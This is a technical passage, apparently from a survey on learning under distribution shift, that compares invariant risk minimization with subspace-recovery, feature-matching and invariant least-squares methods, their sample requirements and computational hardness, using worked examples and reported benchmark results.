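Training was unstable and often ended at the ERM solution unless the penalty weight λ and the learning rate had suitable values, so Rosenfeld and colleagues looked for one setting that worked reasonably well in all five runs. The experiment supports the claim that IRM can find the invariant predictor above the threshold, but it gives little evidence of how often an untuned run would.

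It also cannot settle what happens with seven environments, the boundary case d_e + 1. If the spurious variances were equal, IRM should succeed, by the calculation above. If they differed, a spurious solution with lower risk might exist, but only one vector of spurious weights would satisfy the constraint, so gradient descent could easily miss it. IRM would then find the intended predictor only because the optimiser had failed to minimise the objective. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the occasional successes with six environments.

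## Can the features be separated with fewer environments?

In the linear Gaussian model, two training environments can be enough to isolate the invariant features, no matter how many spurious features there are. Methods that do this require the distribution of the features given the label to be the same in every environment, whereas IRM requires the expected label given the features to be the same.

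The invariant features pass both tests because z_c has the same mean and variance within each class in every environment. The combination 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ from the running example passes only the first test. Its mean and variance in class +1 both double from environment 1 to environment 2, and IRM does not detect the change because it compares only their ratio.

If the class proportions are also constant, the new test is strictly stronger. By Bayes' rule, the class proportions and the distribution of the features given the label determine the distribution of the label given the features.

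The new test is also easier to compute with. The mean of a score w·x within a class is linear in w, so requiring it to be equal across environments gives linear equations, whose solutions form a subspace. The IRM constraint, by contrast, gives a set of intersecting ellipsoids.

### ISR-Mean: comparing class means

Wang and colleagues use this idea in a method called invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR), which has two versions. The first, ISR-Mean, has four steps:

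1. In each environment, average the inputs of all examples labelled +1. With unlimited data the average is Aμ_c + Bμ_e.
2. Apply principal component analysis to the E averages. This subtracts their overall mean, then finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much the averages vary along them.
3. Keep the d_c directions with the least variation.
4. Project all the inputs onto these directions and fit a classifier to the pooled data by ERM.

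The term Aμ_c is the same in every average, so two averages differ only by B(μ_e − μ_e'). With d_e + 1 environments in general position, these differences span every direction in which the spurious features can move the input. If the averages do not vary along a direction p, then pᵀB = 0, so pᵀx = pᵀAz_c, which contains no spurious feature. There are d_c linearly independent directions of this kind, and they determine z_c up to an invertible linear map. After x is projected onto them, every environment has the same joint distribution of features and label, so ERM returns the optimal invariant predictor.

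We can try this on the running example with the earlier mixed inputs x₁ = z_c + z₁, x₂ = z₁ + z₂ and x₃ = z₂. The third environment has spurious mean (1, 1) and variance 1.

| Environment | Average input in class +1 | Value of x₁ − x₂ + x₃ | Value of 3z₁ + 2z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 0) | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | (1, 3, 3) | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | (2, 2, 1) | 1 | 5 |

With only environments 1 and 2, ISR-Mean cannot distinguish z_c from the spurious combination 3z₁ + 2z₂, because both have the same average in each environment as in the other. When the third environment is added, the only combination with a constant average, up to scale, is x₁ − x₂ + x₃, which equals z_c.

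IRM failed on these same three environments, where it chose the weights (2.73; 1, 1). ISR-Mean succeeds because it never uses the variances. It requires d_e + 1 environments, while IRM can need one more when the variances differ, although Wang and colleagues, following the published theorem, describe the two requirements as equal. ISR-Mean also can't get stuck in a local minimum, because it consists of an eigenvalue calculation and a convex fit.

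The third environment is only just different enough from the other two to separate the features. Without the mixing, the variance of the three environment averages is 2.2 along the main direction of variation, 0.017 along the second and zero along z_c. In a small sample, noise could easily hide the difference between 0.017 and zero.

### More classes, fewer environments

The requirement of d_e + 1 environments comes partly from assuming that the two classes have opposite means. The averages for class −1 are then the averages for class +1 with the sign changed, so they add no information. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, drop this assumption and allow k classes. With E environments, each class supplies E − 1 differences between environment averages, and the method needs k(E − 1) to be at least d_e. If the differences are in general position,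 ⌈d_e/k⌉ + 1 environments are enough, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 100 spurious features and ten classes, the requirement falls from 101 environments to 11.

For example, suppose the spurious means in class −1 of the running example were (−1, 0) and (0, −1) instead of (−2, 0) and (0, −3). The difference between environments would be (2, −3) in class +1 and (−1, 1) in class −1. These two vectors span both spurious dimensions, so the first two environments would be enough to separate the features.

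The same paper gives a version for regression, in which the invariant features cause the target. Regression has no classes to condition on, so this version applies principal component analysis to the average of all inputs in each environment. It requires the invariant features to have the same average in every environment, and it again needs d_e + 1 environments.

### ISR-Cov: comparing class covariances

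The second version in the original ISR paper, ISR-Cov, replaces the averages with covariance matrices. In class +1 of environment e, the covariance of the inputs is

σ_c²AAᵀ + σ_e²BBᵀ.

Subtracting one environment's covariance from another's cancels the first term and leaves a multiple of BBᵀ. The method keeps the d_c directions whose eigenvalues in this difference are closest to zero, then fits a classifier as before. With unlimited data, these are exactly the directions p with pᵀB = 0. Because the variance changes in every spurious direction, a single subtraction is enough to identify them all, so the method needs only two environments with different spurious variances, whatever the value of d_e. It does not depend on the spurious means.

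In the running example, the covariance matrices are diag(1, 1, 1) and diag(1, 2, 2). Their difference is diag(0, 1, 1), so z_c is the only direction with eigenvalue zero. With the mixed inputs, the difference is the matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which maps (1, −1, 1) to zero, so the method again finds x₁ − x₂ + x₃. The method obtains the optimal invariant predictor from these two environments, whereas IRM learns a classifier from them that has error rates of 58% and 80% after a reversal.

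ISR-Cov cannot separate the features using only environments 1 and 3, because the spurious variance is 1 in both. When the variances are close but not equal, sampling noise can hide the difference. Wang and colleagues therefore propose repeating the calculation for many pairs of environments and combining the resulting subspaces.

The method also relies on two other properties of the model. First, all the spurious variances change together. If only the variance of z₁ changed, from 1 to 2, the covariance difference would be diag(0, 1, 0), and the method could not distinguish z₂ from z_c. Second, the covariance between invariant and spurious features, given the label, stays constant. Suppose instead that the variance of a single spurious feature z₁ rises from 1 to 2 while its covariance with z_c rises from 0 to 0.5. The difference then has rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) and no zero eigenvalue,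 and the direction with the eigenvalue closest to zero is z_c − 0.41z₁. ISR-Mean would still find the right direction, given enough environments, because it uses only means.

Chen and colleagues independently describe a similar subtraction in an appendix and call it "extremely brittle", because it depends so closely on the model.

### How well ISR works on data

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on the linear benchmark tasks of Aubin and colleagues, which have five spurious features, using 2 to 10 environments. They repeated every test with 50 random seeds. The results matched the theory:

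- On a Gaussian task with equal spurious variances, ISR-Mean matched the optimal invariant predictor once there were more than five environments. IRMv1 needed more.
- On a variant in which each environment had its own spurious standard deviation, ISR-Cov matched it from two environments onward.
- On the linear version of the cows and camels problem, both versions needed only a few environments.

In the cows and camels task, the distribution of the invariant features within each class is practically constant, and only the proportion of cows changes. ISR's result there therefore doesn't show that it works when only the label given the features is stable, even though the task computes the label from the invariant features. The task is also easier than its five spurious features suggest, because the spurious class means differ along just one direction.

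For real data, Wang and colleagues kept the features of a trained neural network and replaced only its last layer with an ISR classifier. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group, where a group is a combination of a class and a spurious attribute, such as waterbirds on land. GroupDRO trains a model to minimise the loss of the worst group.

| Dataset and task | Training method | Original last layer | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
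|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | ERM | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | ERM | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| CelebA | GroupDRO | 88.2% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | ERM | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| MultiNLI | GroupDRO | 78.4% | 79.0% | 78.9% |

The gains are large when the network was trained by ERM and small when it was trained by GroupDRO. In one case, ISR-Mean was slightly worse than the original layer, although the paper describes the improvement as universal. The largest gain came from applying ISR-Cov to the ERM network on CelebA, but this also reduced the network's average accuracy from 95.1% to 90.1%.

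Neither ISR-Mean nor ISR-Cov is reliably better. On Waterbirds features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, an ordinary linear classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 53.0%. ISR-Mean raised this to 71.8%, but ISR-Cov raised it only to 55.8%.

The environments in these tests were unusually informative. For Waterbirds, one environment contained all the pictures with a water background and the other all those with a land background, so the environment label was the spurious attribute. Few datasets come with such labels, but ISR does not need them for every example. ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% on the ERM network with labels for a random 10% of the training images, and ISR-Cov reached 80.9% with labels for 50%.

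### Iterative feature matching

Chen and colleagues study a model in which the spurious features can have almost any covariance matrix. In each environment, this covariance is the sum of a matrix that an adversary may choose and a random matrix GGᵀ, where the entries of G are independent standard normal variables. Their method, iterative feature matching, looks for projections of the input whose covariance given the label is the same in several environments.

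This requirement is weaker than ISR-Cov's because it constrains only the covariance matrix of the projected features, not their covariance with the rest of the input. A spurious combination can therefore satisfy it by coincidence. If z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated and have variances 1 and 2 in one environment and 2 and 1 in the other, their sum has variance 3 in both. ISR-Cov would reject this sum because its covariance with z₁ changes from 1 to 2.

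We can count equations to find how many environments it takes to rule out such coincidences. Suppose there are 100 spurious features. One combination of length 1 has 99 free parameters, and comparing its variance in two environments gives one equation. Ruling out all such combinations would take 100 comparisons, or 101 environments. But for a set of 50 perpendicular combinations, all the variances and covariances must match, which gives 1,275 equations per comparison. A 50-dimensional subspace has only 2,500 free parameters, so two comparisons, which give 2,550 equations and require three environments, are enough to rule out any set that large.

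The method exploits this by working in rounds:

1. Divide the environments into separate groups.
2. Using the first group, find the largest set of perpendicular directions on which the class covariances match. This keeps all the invariant features and fewer than half of the spurious dimensions.
3. Project the data onto these directions and repeat with the next group.
4. When only d_c directions remain, fit a classifier by ERM.

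By the same count, three environments per round would reduce 100 spurious dimensions to at most 49, then 24, 11, 5, 2 and 0, using 18 environments in total. Each round needs a new group of environments so that their random covariances are independent of the projection chosen so far. A combination that matched by coincidence in one group is then unlikely to match in the next.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method finds the optimal invariant predictor after a number of rounds proportional to log d_e. With the size their main lemma gives for each round's group of environments, the total number of environments grows as (log d_e)², still far more slowly than d_e. They describe this total as logarithmic, which leaves out logarithmic factors in the group size.

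Other methods can still fail in this model, despite the random covariances. Chen and colleagues' earlier results hold here when there are no more environments than spurious features. Spurious combinations can then pass the IRM test, and a classifier is guaranteed to fail after a reversal if its accuracy is at least F(2‖μ_c‖/σ) in every training environment, where σ is the smaller of the standard deviations of the invariant features and the fixed part of the spurious noise.

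This threshold can be low. Suppose σ is 1 and the complete mean vector has length 1, spread evenly over 1,000 features, ten of which are invariant. Then ‖μ_c‖ is 0.1 and the threshold is 58%. The theorem does not prove that ERM reaches the threshold, but ERM usually will when there are many informative spurious features.

In an experiment with 3 invariant and 32 spurious features, iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments between 3 and 15. A second experiment used images of handwritten digits with an added row of 28 noise pixels. The mean of the noise depended on the digit, and its covariance depended on the environment. In the test data, the noise was unrelated to the digit.

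For the digits, Chen and colleagues adapted CORAL, an existing method that trains a network while penalising differences in the means and covariances of its features. The results for a three-layer network with successively narrower layers were as follows.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 56.0% |
| IRM | 56.1% |
| CORAL, matching the last layer only | 65.2% |
| CORAL, matching each layer on a separate group of environments | 75.5% |
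| CORAL, matching every layer on all environments | 77.9% |

The proof requires separate groups, but using them slightly reduced accuracy here. Narrowing the layers mattered more. When all three layers had the same width, matching every layer reached only about 70% accuracy. Chen and colleagues chose every method's settings by test accuracy, so all these figures are somewhat inflated.

### Keeping the expected feature constant

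*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya) derives a related condition, MRI ("mirror reflected IRM"), by reversing the roles of features and label in IRM. MRI requires the expected output of the predictor f given the label, E[f(x) | y], to be the same in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that E[f(x)y] be the same.

For a linear predictor, each pair of environments gives one linear equation. With more than d_e environments in general position, these equations force all the spurious weights to zero. The proof does not require Gaussian noise or a binary label. MRI-v1 therefore needs as many environments as ISR-Mean. In the Gaussian model with balanced classes, both methods require the class mean of the score to stay the same across environments.

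In the running example, environments 1 and 2 allow MRI-v1 to use both z_c and 3z₁ + 2z₂. The predictor with the lowest squared error uses both. Its error rates are 2.8% and 6.3% in training, and 71% and 68% after a reversal.

MRI's advantage over IRM is that it is easier to optimise. Huh and Baidya analyse a regression with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two environments. The IRMv1 constraints have four solutions: zero, the invariant predictor and two predictors that use the spurious feature, one of which has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor. MRI-v1 has a single linear constraint and one minimum, which gradient descent reached from every starting point.

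Their image experiments suggest that IRM performs poorly partly because of how it is usually trained. On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 with the usual penalty had a test accuracy of 23%, often because the network collapsed to a constant output. With an augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts a multiplier for each constraint during training, IRMv1 reached 66%, compared with 65% for MRI-v1. But MRI-v1's loss was more stable, at 0.63 in training and 0.64 in testing, while IRMv1's rose from 0.62 to 0.69. On another image task, in which the label depended on shape and the spurious feature was texture, MRI-v1 reached 86% and IRMv1 at best 77%.

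### Measuring the source of the change

A single training environment can be enough if the data include the variable responsible for the unstable correlation. In *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem*, Bounos, Groisman and colleagues (2025) assume that a confounder Z influences the inputs X and is correlated with the target Y. They allow this correlation to change between environments but assume that the distribution of X given Y and Z stays the same. They look for a feature W, a linear function of X, that predicts Y well and is independent of Z given Y. Such a feature has the same distribution given Y in every environment.

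Conditional independence is awkward to impose directly, so the method first removes from Z everything that Y explains. Optimal transport does this by moving the values of Z as little as possible to make them independent of Y. The transported Z follows a distribution called a barycenter, a kind of average of the distributions of Z for the different values of Y. For jointly Gaussian variables, the transported Z is the residual from regressing Z on Y, plus the mean of Z. A linear feature is independent of Z given Y exactly when it is uncorrelated with this residual.

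For one target and one confounder, the method rescales X to have the identity as its covariance matrix and chooses a vector a of length 1 that maximises

(1 − λ)(a·C)²/Var(Y) − λ(a·D)².

The solution is the leading eigenvector of (1 − λ)CCᵀ/Var(Y) − λDDᵀ, where C is the covariance of X with Y, and D is the covariance of X with the residual scaled to variance 1. At λ = 0 the method is least squares, and as λ approaches 1 it removes the influence of Z completely.

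In their toy example, X1 = Z + noise and X2 = Y − Z + noise. Adding X1 and X2 cancels Z, and the method also cancels Z as λ approaches 1. Suppose Y, Z and the noise terms each have variance 1, and Y and Z have correlation 0.8 in training. Least squares then has a mean squared error of 0.62, compared with 0.67 for the best predictor based on the sum. If the correlation changes to −0.8, the error of least squares rises to 1.18, which is worse than always predicting the mean, while the error of the sum-based predictor stays at 0.67.

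A surrogate S can be used instead of measuring Z if S affects X only through Y and Z, and the covariance of S and Z, given Y, has full rank. In a simulation with a four-dimensional confounder and a five-dimensional surrogate, the relative error of least squares was about three times as large in the new environment as in training. For the new method, the two errors became almost equal as λ approached 1.

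Bounos and colleagues also compared methods on 2,377 pairs of training and test distributions for the toy example. Their method had the lowest test error in 42.9% of the pairs, least squares in 37.9% and anchor regression in 19.2%. For each pair, they chose the penalty that minimised the test error, which a user without labels from the new environment could not do. The comparison therefore shows how well the methods can perform with ideal settings.

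### When only the label given the features is stable

All these methods can fail if the distribution of the invariant features given the label changes. Suppose that in environment 2 of the running example, z_c has class means 2 and −2 and variance 2, instead of means 1 and −1 and variance 1. Everything else, including the third environment, stays the same. The best weight on z_c is still 2 · 2/2 = 2, so the distribution of the label given z_c does not change. This could happen if z_c causes the label and becomes more spread out in the population.

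| Method | Weights when z_c given the label is fixed | Weights when only the label given z_c is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| IRM, environments 1 to 3 | (2.73; 1, 1) | (2; 0, 0) |
| ISR-Mean or MRI-v1, environments 1 to 3 | (2; 0, 0) | proportional to (−1; 1, 1) |
| ISR-Cov, environments 1 and 2 | (2; 0, 0) | not determined |

For ISR-Mean, the averages in class +1 are now (1; 2, 0), (2; 0, 3) and (1; 1, 1). The only combination with a constant average is z₁ + z₂ − z_c, so the classifier relies on the spurious features and gives z_c the wrong sign. It misclassifies 28% of examples in environments 1 and 3 and 34% in environment 2. If the spurious means reverse, it misclassifies at least 95%. The predictor 2z_c would misclassify 15.9% in environments 1 and 3 and 7.9% in environment 2, with or without a reversal.

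ISR-Cov subtracts the two environments' covariance matrices, diag(1, 1, 1) and diag(2, 2, 2), so every direction appears to have changed equally. Feature matching finds no direction along which the two environments match.

The same change makes IRM succeed. For a score with weights (a; b, c), subtracting the feasibility conditions from one another gives 4b = 3c = 2(b + c), so b and c are both zero. The only feasible predictors are then 2z_c and zero, and IRM returns 2z_c.

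In the three-variable regression from the first section, IRM again succeeds where a method based on the features given the label fails. For a predictor with weights v1 and v2, E[fY] is s(v1 + 2v2), which is the same at s = 10 and s = 20 only if it is zero. MRI-v1 therefore returns the constant zero, the best predictor uncorrelated with Y, instead of X1. The full MRI condition rules out no linear predictor, because the expected values of X1 and X2 given Y are Y/2 and Y for every s, so the method returns pooled least squares. Huh and Baidya acknowledge that MRI needs both the label and the invariant features to have constant distributions, and here the variances of both change.

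IRM has the opposite weakness. Suppose the distribution of the features given the label is fixed, but the share of the label +1 rises from 50% in one environment to 90% in another, as when a disease becomes more common. The log-odds given z_c are then 2z_c in the first environment and 2z_c + 2.2 in the second, so no single classifier is optimal in both. The log-odds shift by the same amount for every linear featurizer, so none satisfies the IRM constraint. ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov still isolate z_c, because they compare examples with the same label. Only the bias of the final classifier needs correcting, and Bounos and colleagues show how to do this by reweighting the training examples when the class proportions in the new environment are known.

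Users of ISR-Mean can check part of its assumption. With d_e + 1 environments, some direction always has a constant class mean, so the method returns an answer whether or not the assumption holds. But invariant features should also have a constant class variance. In the failed example above, the variance of z₁ + z₂ − z_c is 3 in environments 1 and 3 but 6 in environment 2, so a user could detect the problem before using the classifier.

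## How much data and computation does the separation take?

The amount of data needed to isolate the invariant features depends on how many directions the learner has to distinguish and how much the spurious links differ between environments. Even if the learner knows every covariance exactly, finding an invariant set of variables can be computationally hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every linear problem of this kind.

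### The cost of locating a subspace

Zhou and colleagues analyse a regression in which the d inputs and the target Y are jointly Gaussian. The invariant features occupy a subspace of dimension k (d_c in the earlier notation), and the spurious features occupy the perpendicular subspace of dimension d − k (earlier d_e). The distribution of the invariant features and their relation to Y are the same in every environment. The learner has n examples from each of E environments and has to find the invariant subspace.

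The error is a distance between the estimated and the true subspace. When k = 1, its square is 2 sin²φ, where φ is the angle between the two directions. Under conditions discussed below, the best achievable average squared distance is proportional to

k(d − k)/(nE).

The denominator is the total number of examples. The numerator, k(d − k), counts the possible errors, since each of the k invariant directions can tilt toward each of the d − k spurious ones. It is 2 for one invariant and two spurious features, and 1,000 for 10 invariant and 100 spurious features. The theory gives no numerical constant, so we can use it to compare two problems but not to calculate how many examples either one needs.

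The task is much easier if the learner observes the features separately. Suppose each spurious feature's correlation with Y varies by at least Δ between environments, while the invariant features' correlations stay constant. The learner can then check one feature at a time, using a number of examples per environment proportional to log(dE)/Δ², which grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

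### Why different environments are worth more than many

The rate above treats the difference between environments as fixed. To see its effect, Zhou and colleagues use a model in which

- Y is a weighted sum of the invariant features plus noise;
- the spurious features are μ_e Y plus independent noise of variance 1, where only the vector μ_e depends on the environment.

Their separation parameter γ measures how far the expected value of a spurious feature, given the invariant features, moves between environments. In this model it is the largest difference between environments in any component of μ_e. The critical number of examples per environment is proportional to

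k(d − k)/(Eγ²).

By the theorem, every estimator has a worst-case error above some constant with fewer than half this number. With more than twice this number, some estimator has an average squared error of at most a constant times k(d − k)/(nEγ²). Halving γ therefore quadruples the data required, which means four times as many environments if their size stays the same.

The square comes from sampling noise. Suppose a spurious feature in the classification model has variance 1 and mean 2 in one environment and 3 in another. Multiplying the feature by the label and averaging over n examples estimates each mean with a standard error of 1/√n, so the difference has a standard error of √(2/n). With 50 examples per environment, this standard error is one fifth of the true difference. If the means are 2 and 2.1, the difference is ten times smaller, and the same relative precision takes 5,000 examples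 per environment, a hundred times as many.

A large γ is not enough, because it describes only the feature that changes most. The environments also have to differ in every spurious direction. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues define the environment-difference matrix

𝓕 = Σ (μ_e − μ_e')(μ_e − μ_e')ᵀ,

with one term for each pair of environments. For a direction b of length 1, bᵀ𝓕b adds up the squared differences in b·μ_e. The smallest eigenvalue of 𝓕 therefore belongs to the direction in which the environments differ least. If it is zero, some spurious combination has the same link to Y everywhere.

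The next table uses the spurious means of the running example as the vectors μ_e.

| Environments | γ | Smallest eigenvalue of 𝓕 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| (2, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) | 3 | 0.15 |
| (2, 0), (0, 3) and (−2, 0) | 4 | 18 |

The third environment in the last row is far more useful than the one in the middle row, although γ hardly reflects this. Zhou and colleagues note that their argument more generally gives an error inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue. By that rule, the environments in the last row need about 1/120 as many examples as those in the middle row.

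The matrix has rank at most E − 1, so full rank requires at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious features. Zhou and colleagues prove that full rank identifies the invariant subspace, apart from exceptional cases in which changes cancel. When k = 1 there are no such cases. If a score's regression slope and residual variance are the same in every environment, its covariance c with Y must be too, because the residual variance is Var(Y) minus c times the slope. The score's spurious part b·μ_e is then constant, which full rank rules out unless b is zero. IRM compares only the slopes, so it can need another environment. The stricter test, which also compares residual variances, is safe here because the model keeps the noise in Y fixed.

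### What the rates take for granted

Several conditions behind these rates are assumptions that Zhou and colleagues do not derive from the Gaussian model:

- Near the true subspace, the invariance gap (their measure of how much the prediction of Y changes between environments) grows at least in proportion to the squared distance. Farther away, it stays above a positive constant.
- The likelihood near the true subspace behaves as in a standard estimation problem, a property called local asymptotic normality, and each example carries an amount of information within fixed bounds.
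- For the formula with γ², the smallest eigenvalue of 𝓕 is at least a constant times γ².

Zhou and colleagues prove that if the environments make the problem well behaved, the estimation error falls at the usual rate for a problem with k(d − k) unknowns. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish how often real environments meet this condition. The estimator that attains the rate is also inefficient to compute, and its error bound has an additional term that grows when many wrong subspaces look almost invariant.

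The lower bound with γ² also relies on an assumption in its proof, that the data distributions for two nearby candidate subspaces differ by an amount proportional to γ². If k = 1 and every μ_e is zero, the spurious features are pure noise and γ is zero. The formula then gives an infinite sample size, but ordinary least squares finds the invariant direction from a single environment because nothing else predicts Y. The critical sample size is better read as the amount of data needed to learn from differences between environments, which matters when the spurious features are predictive.

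### Environment invariant linear least squares

If the learner observes the variables separately, two environments can be enough, and the error can fall as fast as in ordinary regression. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, prove this for a method usually abbreviated to EILLS. They assume that the mean of Y given an unknown set of p candidate variables' invariant members is linear, with the same coefficients β* everywhere. The noise in Y may vary between environments. The method minimises

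Σ_e E[(Y − βᵀX)²] + λ Σ_j 1{β_j ≠ 0} Σ_e (E[(Y − βᵀX)X_j])²,

where 1{β_j ≠ 0} is 1 if the predictor uses variable j and 0 otherwise. The penalty is zero when the residual is uncorrelated with every variable the predictor uses, in every environment. In other words, β has to be the least-squares solution on its own variables in each environment. (Fan and colleagues call the penalty weight γ, but it is unrelated to the separation parameter above.)

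IRM imposes one equation per environment on a linear predictor, whereas this penalty imposes one for each variable used. In the three-variable regression with s = 10 and s = 20, the invariant rule, which predicts Y from X1, has no penalty and a total risk of 30. Using X2, with or without X1, lowers the risk to about 1.9 but adds a penalty of at least 0.178λ. The invariant rule is therefore the exact minimizer once λ exceeds about 158. IRMv1 only approaches that rule as its penalty weight goes to infinity.

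The true set of variables can be identified only if every set containing a spurious variable has different least-squares coefficients in at least two environments. A variable is spurious here if its covariance with the invariant rule's residual, averaged over environments, is not zero. For Gaussian data, Fan and colleagues argue that a weaker condition would not be enough, because some other set would then be just as invariant as the true one.

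One of their examples shows how the condition can fail. Let X1 and the noise in Y each have variance 1/2, and let X2 be tY plus noise of variance 1. If t is 1/2 in one environment and 2 in the other, the regression of Y on X2 has coefficient 0.4 in both, so X2 alone is invariant, as is X1 alone. Both have a mean squared error of 0.5 averaged over the two environments, so the risk term cannot be used to choose between them either.

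The required penalty weight depends on the size of the spurious association relative to its variation. In the same example with general values t₁ and t₂, the threshold is roughly proportional to

(t₁ + t₂)²/(t₁ − t₂)²,

provided that t₁t₂ is not close to 1. This ratio is 9 for values of 0.1 and 0.2, and 1,681 for 2 and 2.1, although the difference is 0.1 in both cases. A weak spurious association offers little reduction in risk, so a small variation is enough to expose it. Fan and colleagues make the same point with cows and camels. Backgrounds that match the animal in 51% and 53% of pictures call for a moderate penalty weight, but matches of 90% and 89% call for a much larger one, and with it more data.

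When the problem is well conditioned and λ is above its threshold, the error in the coefficients is at most of order

√(p/(nE)) + p/n.

The first term is the optimal rate for linear regression on the pooled data. The second comes from estimating the covariances in the penalty separately in each environment, so adding environments does not reduce it. With 20 variables and three environments of 1,000 examples each, the first term is 0.082 and the second is 0.02. With more than 50 such environments, the second term is larger.

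Estimating the coefficients well can take less data than selecting the right variables. Suppose there are 20 variables, and a spurious one has a covariance with the noise of at most 0.01 in each of two environments. The formula for reliably excluding it gives about 100,000 examples per environment, up to a constant. With fewer examples, the method may keep the variable, but the error bound still guarantees that its coefficient is small. Fan and colleagues also bound the excess worst-case risk in terms of the coefficient error, for environments where the inputs have bounded second moments. A small coefficient therefore does limited harm even if the variable's relationship with Y later reverses.

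The minimum is hard to find because the indicator in the penalty makes the objective jump whenever a variable is added or removed, and because an exact search goes through all 2^p sets of variables. That is about a million sets for 20 variables and more than 10²¹ for 70. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to non-linear relations and replaces each in-or-out decision with a random switch that gradient descent can adjust, known as a Gumbel approximation. Fan and colleagues use the same approximation in simulations with 70 variables. It works well in practice but is not guaranteed to reach the minimum.

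### Why no fast method works in general

As the first section mentioned, even deciding whether a non-trivial invariant set exists is NP-hard. Gu and colleagues prove this in their paper on computational limits, starting from 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form like "a or not-b or c".

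Each clause has seven combinations of truth values that satisfy it. The proof creates one input variable for each combination, plus one extra variable, so a list of 100 clauses becomes a regression with 701 inputs. In environment 1, the inputs are uncorrelated and every coefficient is 1, whichever set the regression uses. The covariances in environment 2 are such that the coefficients are again all 1 only if the set contains

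- the extra variable;
- exactly one variable for each clause;
- no two variables that assign opposite values to the same letter.

The invariant sets therefore correspond one-to-one with the solutions of the 3SAT problem. Finding the set on which the regressions agree is hard, even though running them is easy.

Because the numbers of solutions match, the problem remains hard even when there is at most one non-trivial invariant set, so poor identification is not the cause. Finding an approximate answer is also hard, since a fast algorithm that always came within a relative squared error of 1/(20d) of some invariant predictor, where d is the number of inputs, would also solve 3SAT. A refined construction extends this result to an error of d^(−ε) for any fixed ε > 0. These problems take exact covariances as input, so more data would not make them easier.

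The general result assumes that P ≠ NP. The version with at most one invariant set uses a randomised translation from 3SAT, so it strictly also needs the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithm. Neither assumption has been proved or refuted. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3SAT takes exponential time (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Combined with the translation, the hypothesis would have implied that finding invariant sets takes time exponential in the number of variables. That conclusion no longer follows, but the proof by Gu and colleagues never used the hypothesis, and an algorithm that is faster than exponential can still be far too slow to use.

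NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so additional structure can make the search easy. Gu and colleagues propose a method that examines only sets of at most q variables. For each variable, the method considers the sets that contain that variable and finds the one whose least-squares predictions vary least between environments. It then fits the pooled data by least squares with a penalty on the absolute size of each variable's coefficient, weighted by the variation found for that variable. This final fit is a convex problem.

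With a large enough penalty, the method recovers the invariant coefficients if the usual identification condition holds and each invariant variable belongs to some invariant set of at most q variables. If the invariant variables are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, q = 1 is enough. A smaller penalty shrinks the unstable coefficients without removing them, which protects against bounded changes in each variable's covariance with Y. The method takes less computation, but its statistical rate is somewhat slower. The error bound for the invariant coefficients is proportional to √((log n + q log d)d/n), which doesn't improve as the number of environments grows.

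Gu and colleagues tried q = 2 on daily stock returns, predicting one company's return from 199 other returns from the same day and the day before. This requires checking 19,900 small sets instead of 2¹⁹⁹. They trained on two periods of 100 days, tuned on a third and measured the share of variance explained in the worst of four later periods. This share averaged 13% for the property company American Tower, compared with 5% for the best competing method. Anchor regression and DRIG did worse than always predicting zero. For Simon Property Group, the method explained 5%, and every competitor did worse than always predicting zero.

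### A gap between what data allow and what algorithms can find

Zhou and colleagues ask a related question about samples: can the data determine the invariant direction when no fast algorithm can extract it? Their answer is yes, if a certain hard problem exists. They assume a source of examples (Z, Y) with the following properties:

- Y depends on Z only through v·Z, where v is a hidden direction with few non-zero entries.
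- A score that can be estimated from polynomially many examples is clearly highest at v.
- A fast program can generate the examples without knowing v.
- No fast algorithm, even a randomised one, can find a direction that overlaps substantially with v.

The construction adds one spurious feature, equal to μ_e Y plus noise. Two environments with different values of μ_e are enough for an exhaustive search over a fine grid of directions to find the invariant direction from polynomially many examples. The search rewards a high score and penalises any change in covariance with Y between environments. A fast algorithm that found this direction from polynomially many examples would also find v, contradicting the last assumption.

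The assumption is much more specific than P ≠ NP. It is motivated by the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Many researchers believe that this is hard when the group is small, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their assumption follows from existing results about it. They treat the hard source of examples as a black box and do not construct one. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not refute the assumption, which concerns random instances and polynomial time, but the assumption is also unproven.

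The theorem is also limited as a result about spurious correlations, because all the difficulty is in finding v, which would be just as hard without the spurious feature. The distribution of (Z, Y) is the same in both environments, and the spurious feature is easy to spot because its covariance with Y changes. In the proof by Gu and colleagues, by contrast, the difficulty comes from comparing environments.

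The hardness also does not apply to the Gaussian model behind the sample-size formula. In that model, the average of XY in environment e is a fixed vector plus Var(Y)μ_e. When 𝓕 has full rank, comparing these averages the way ISR-Mean compares class means is enough to find the invariant subspace. Zhou and colleagues list such spectral methods among the cases where fast recovery is possible.

### Experiments on sample size and diversity

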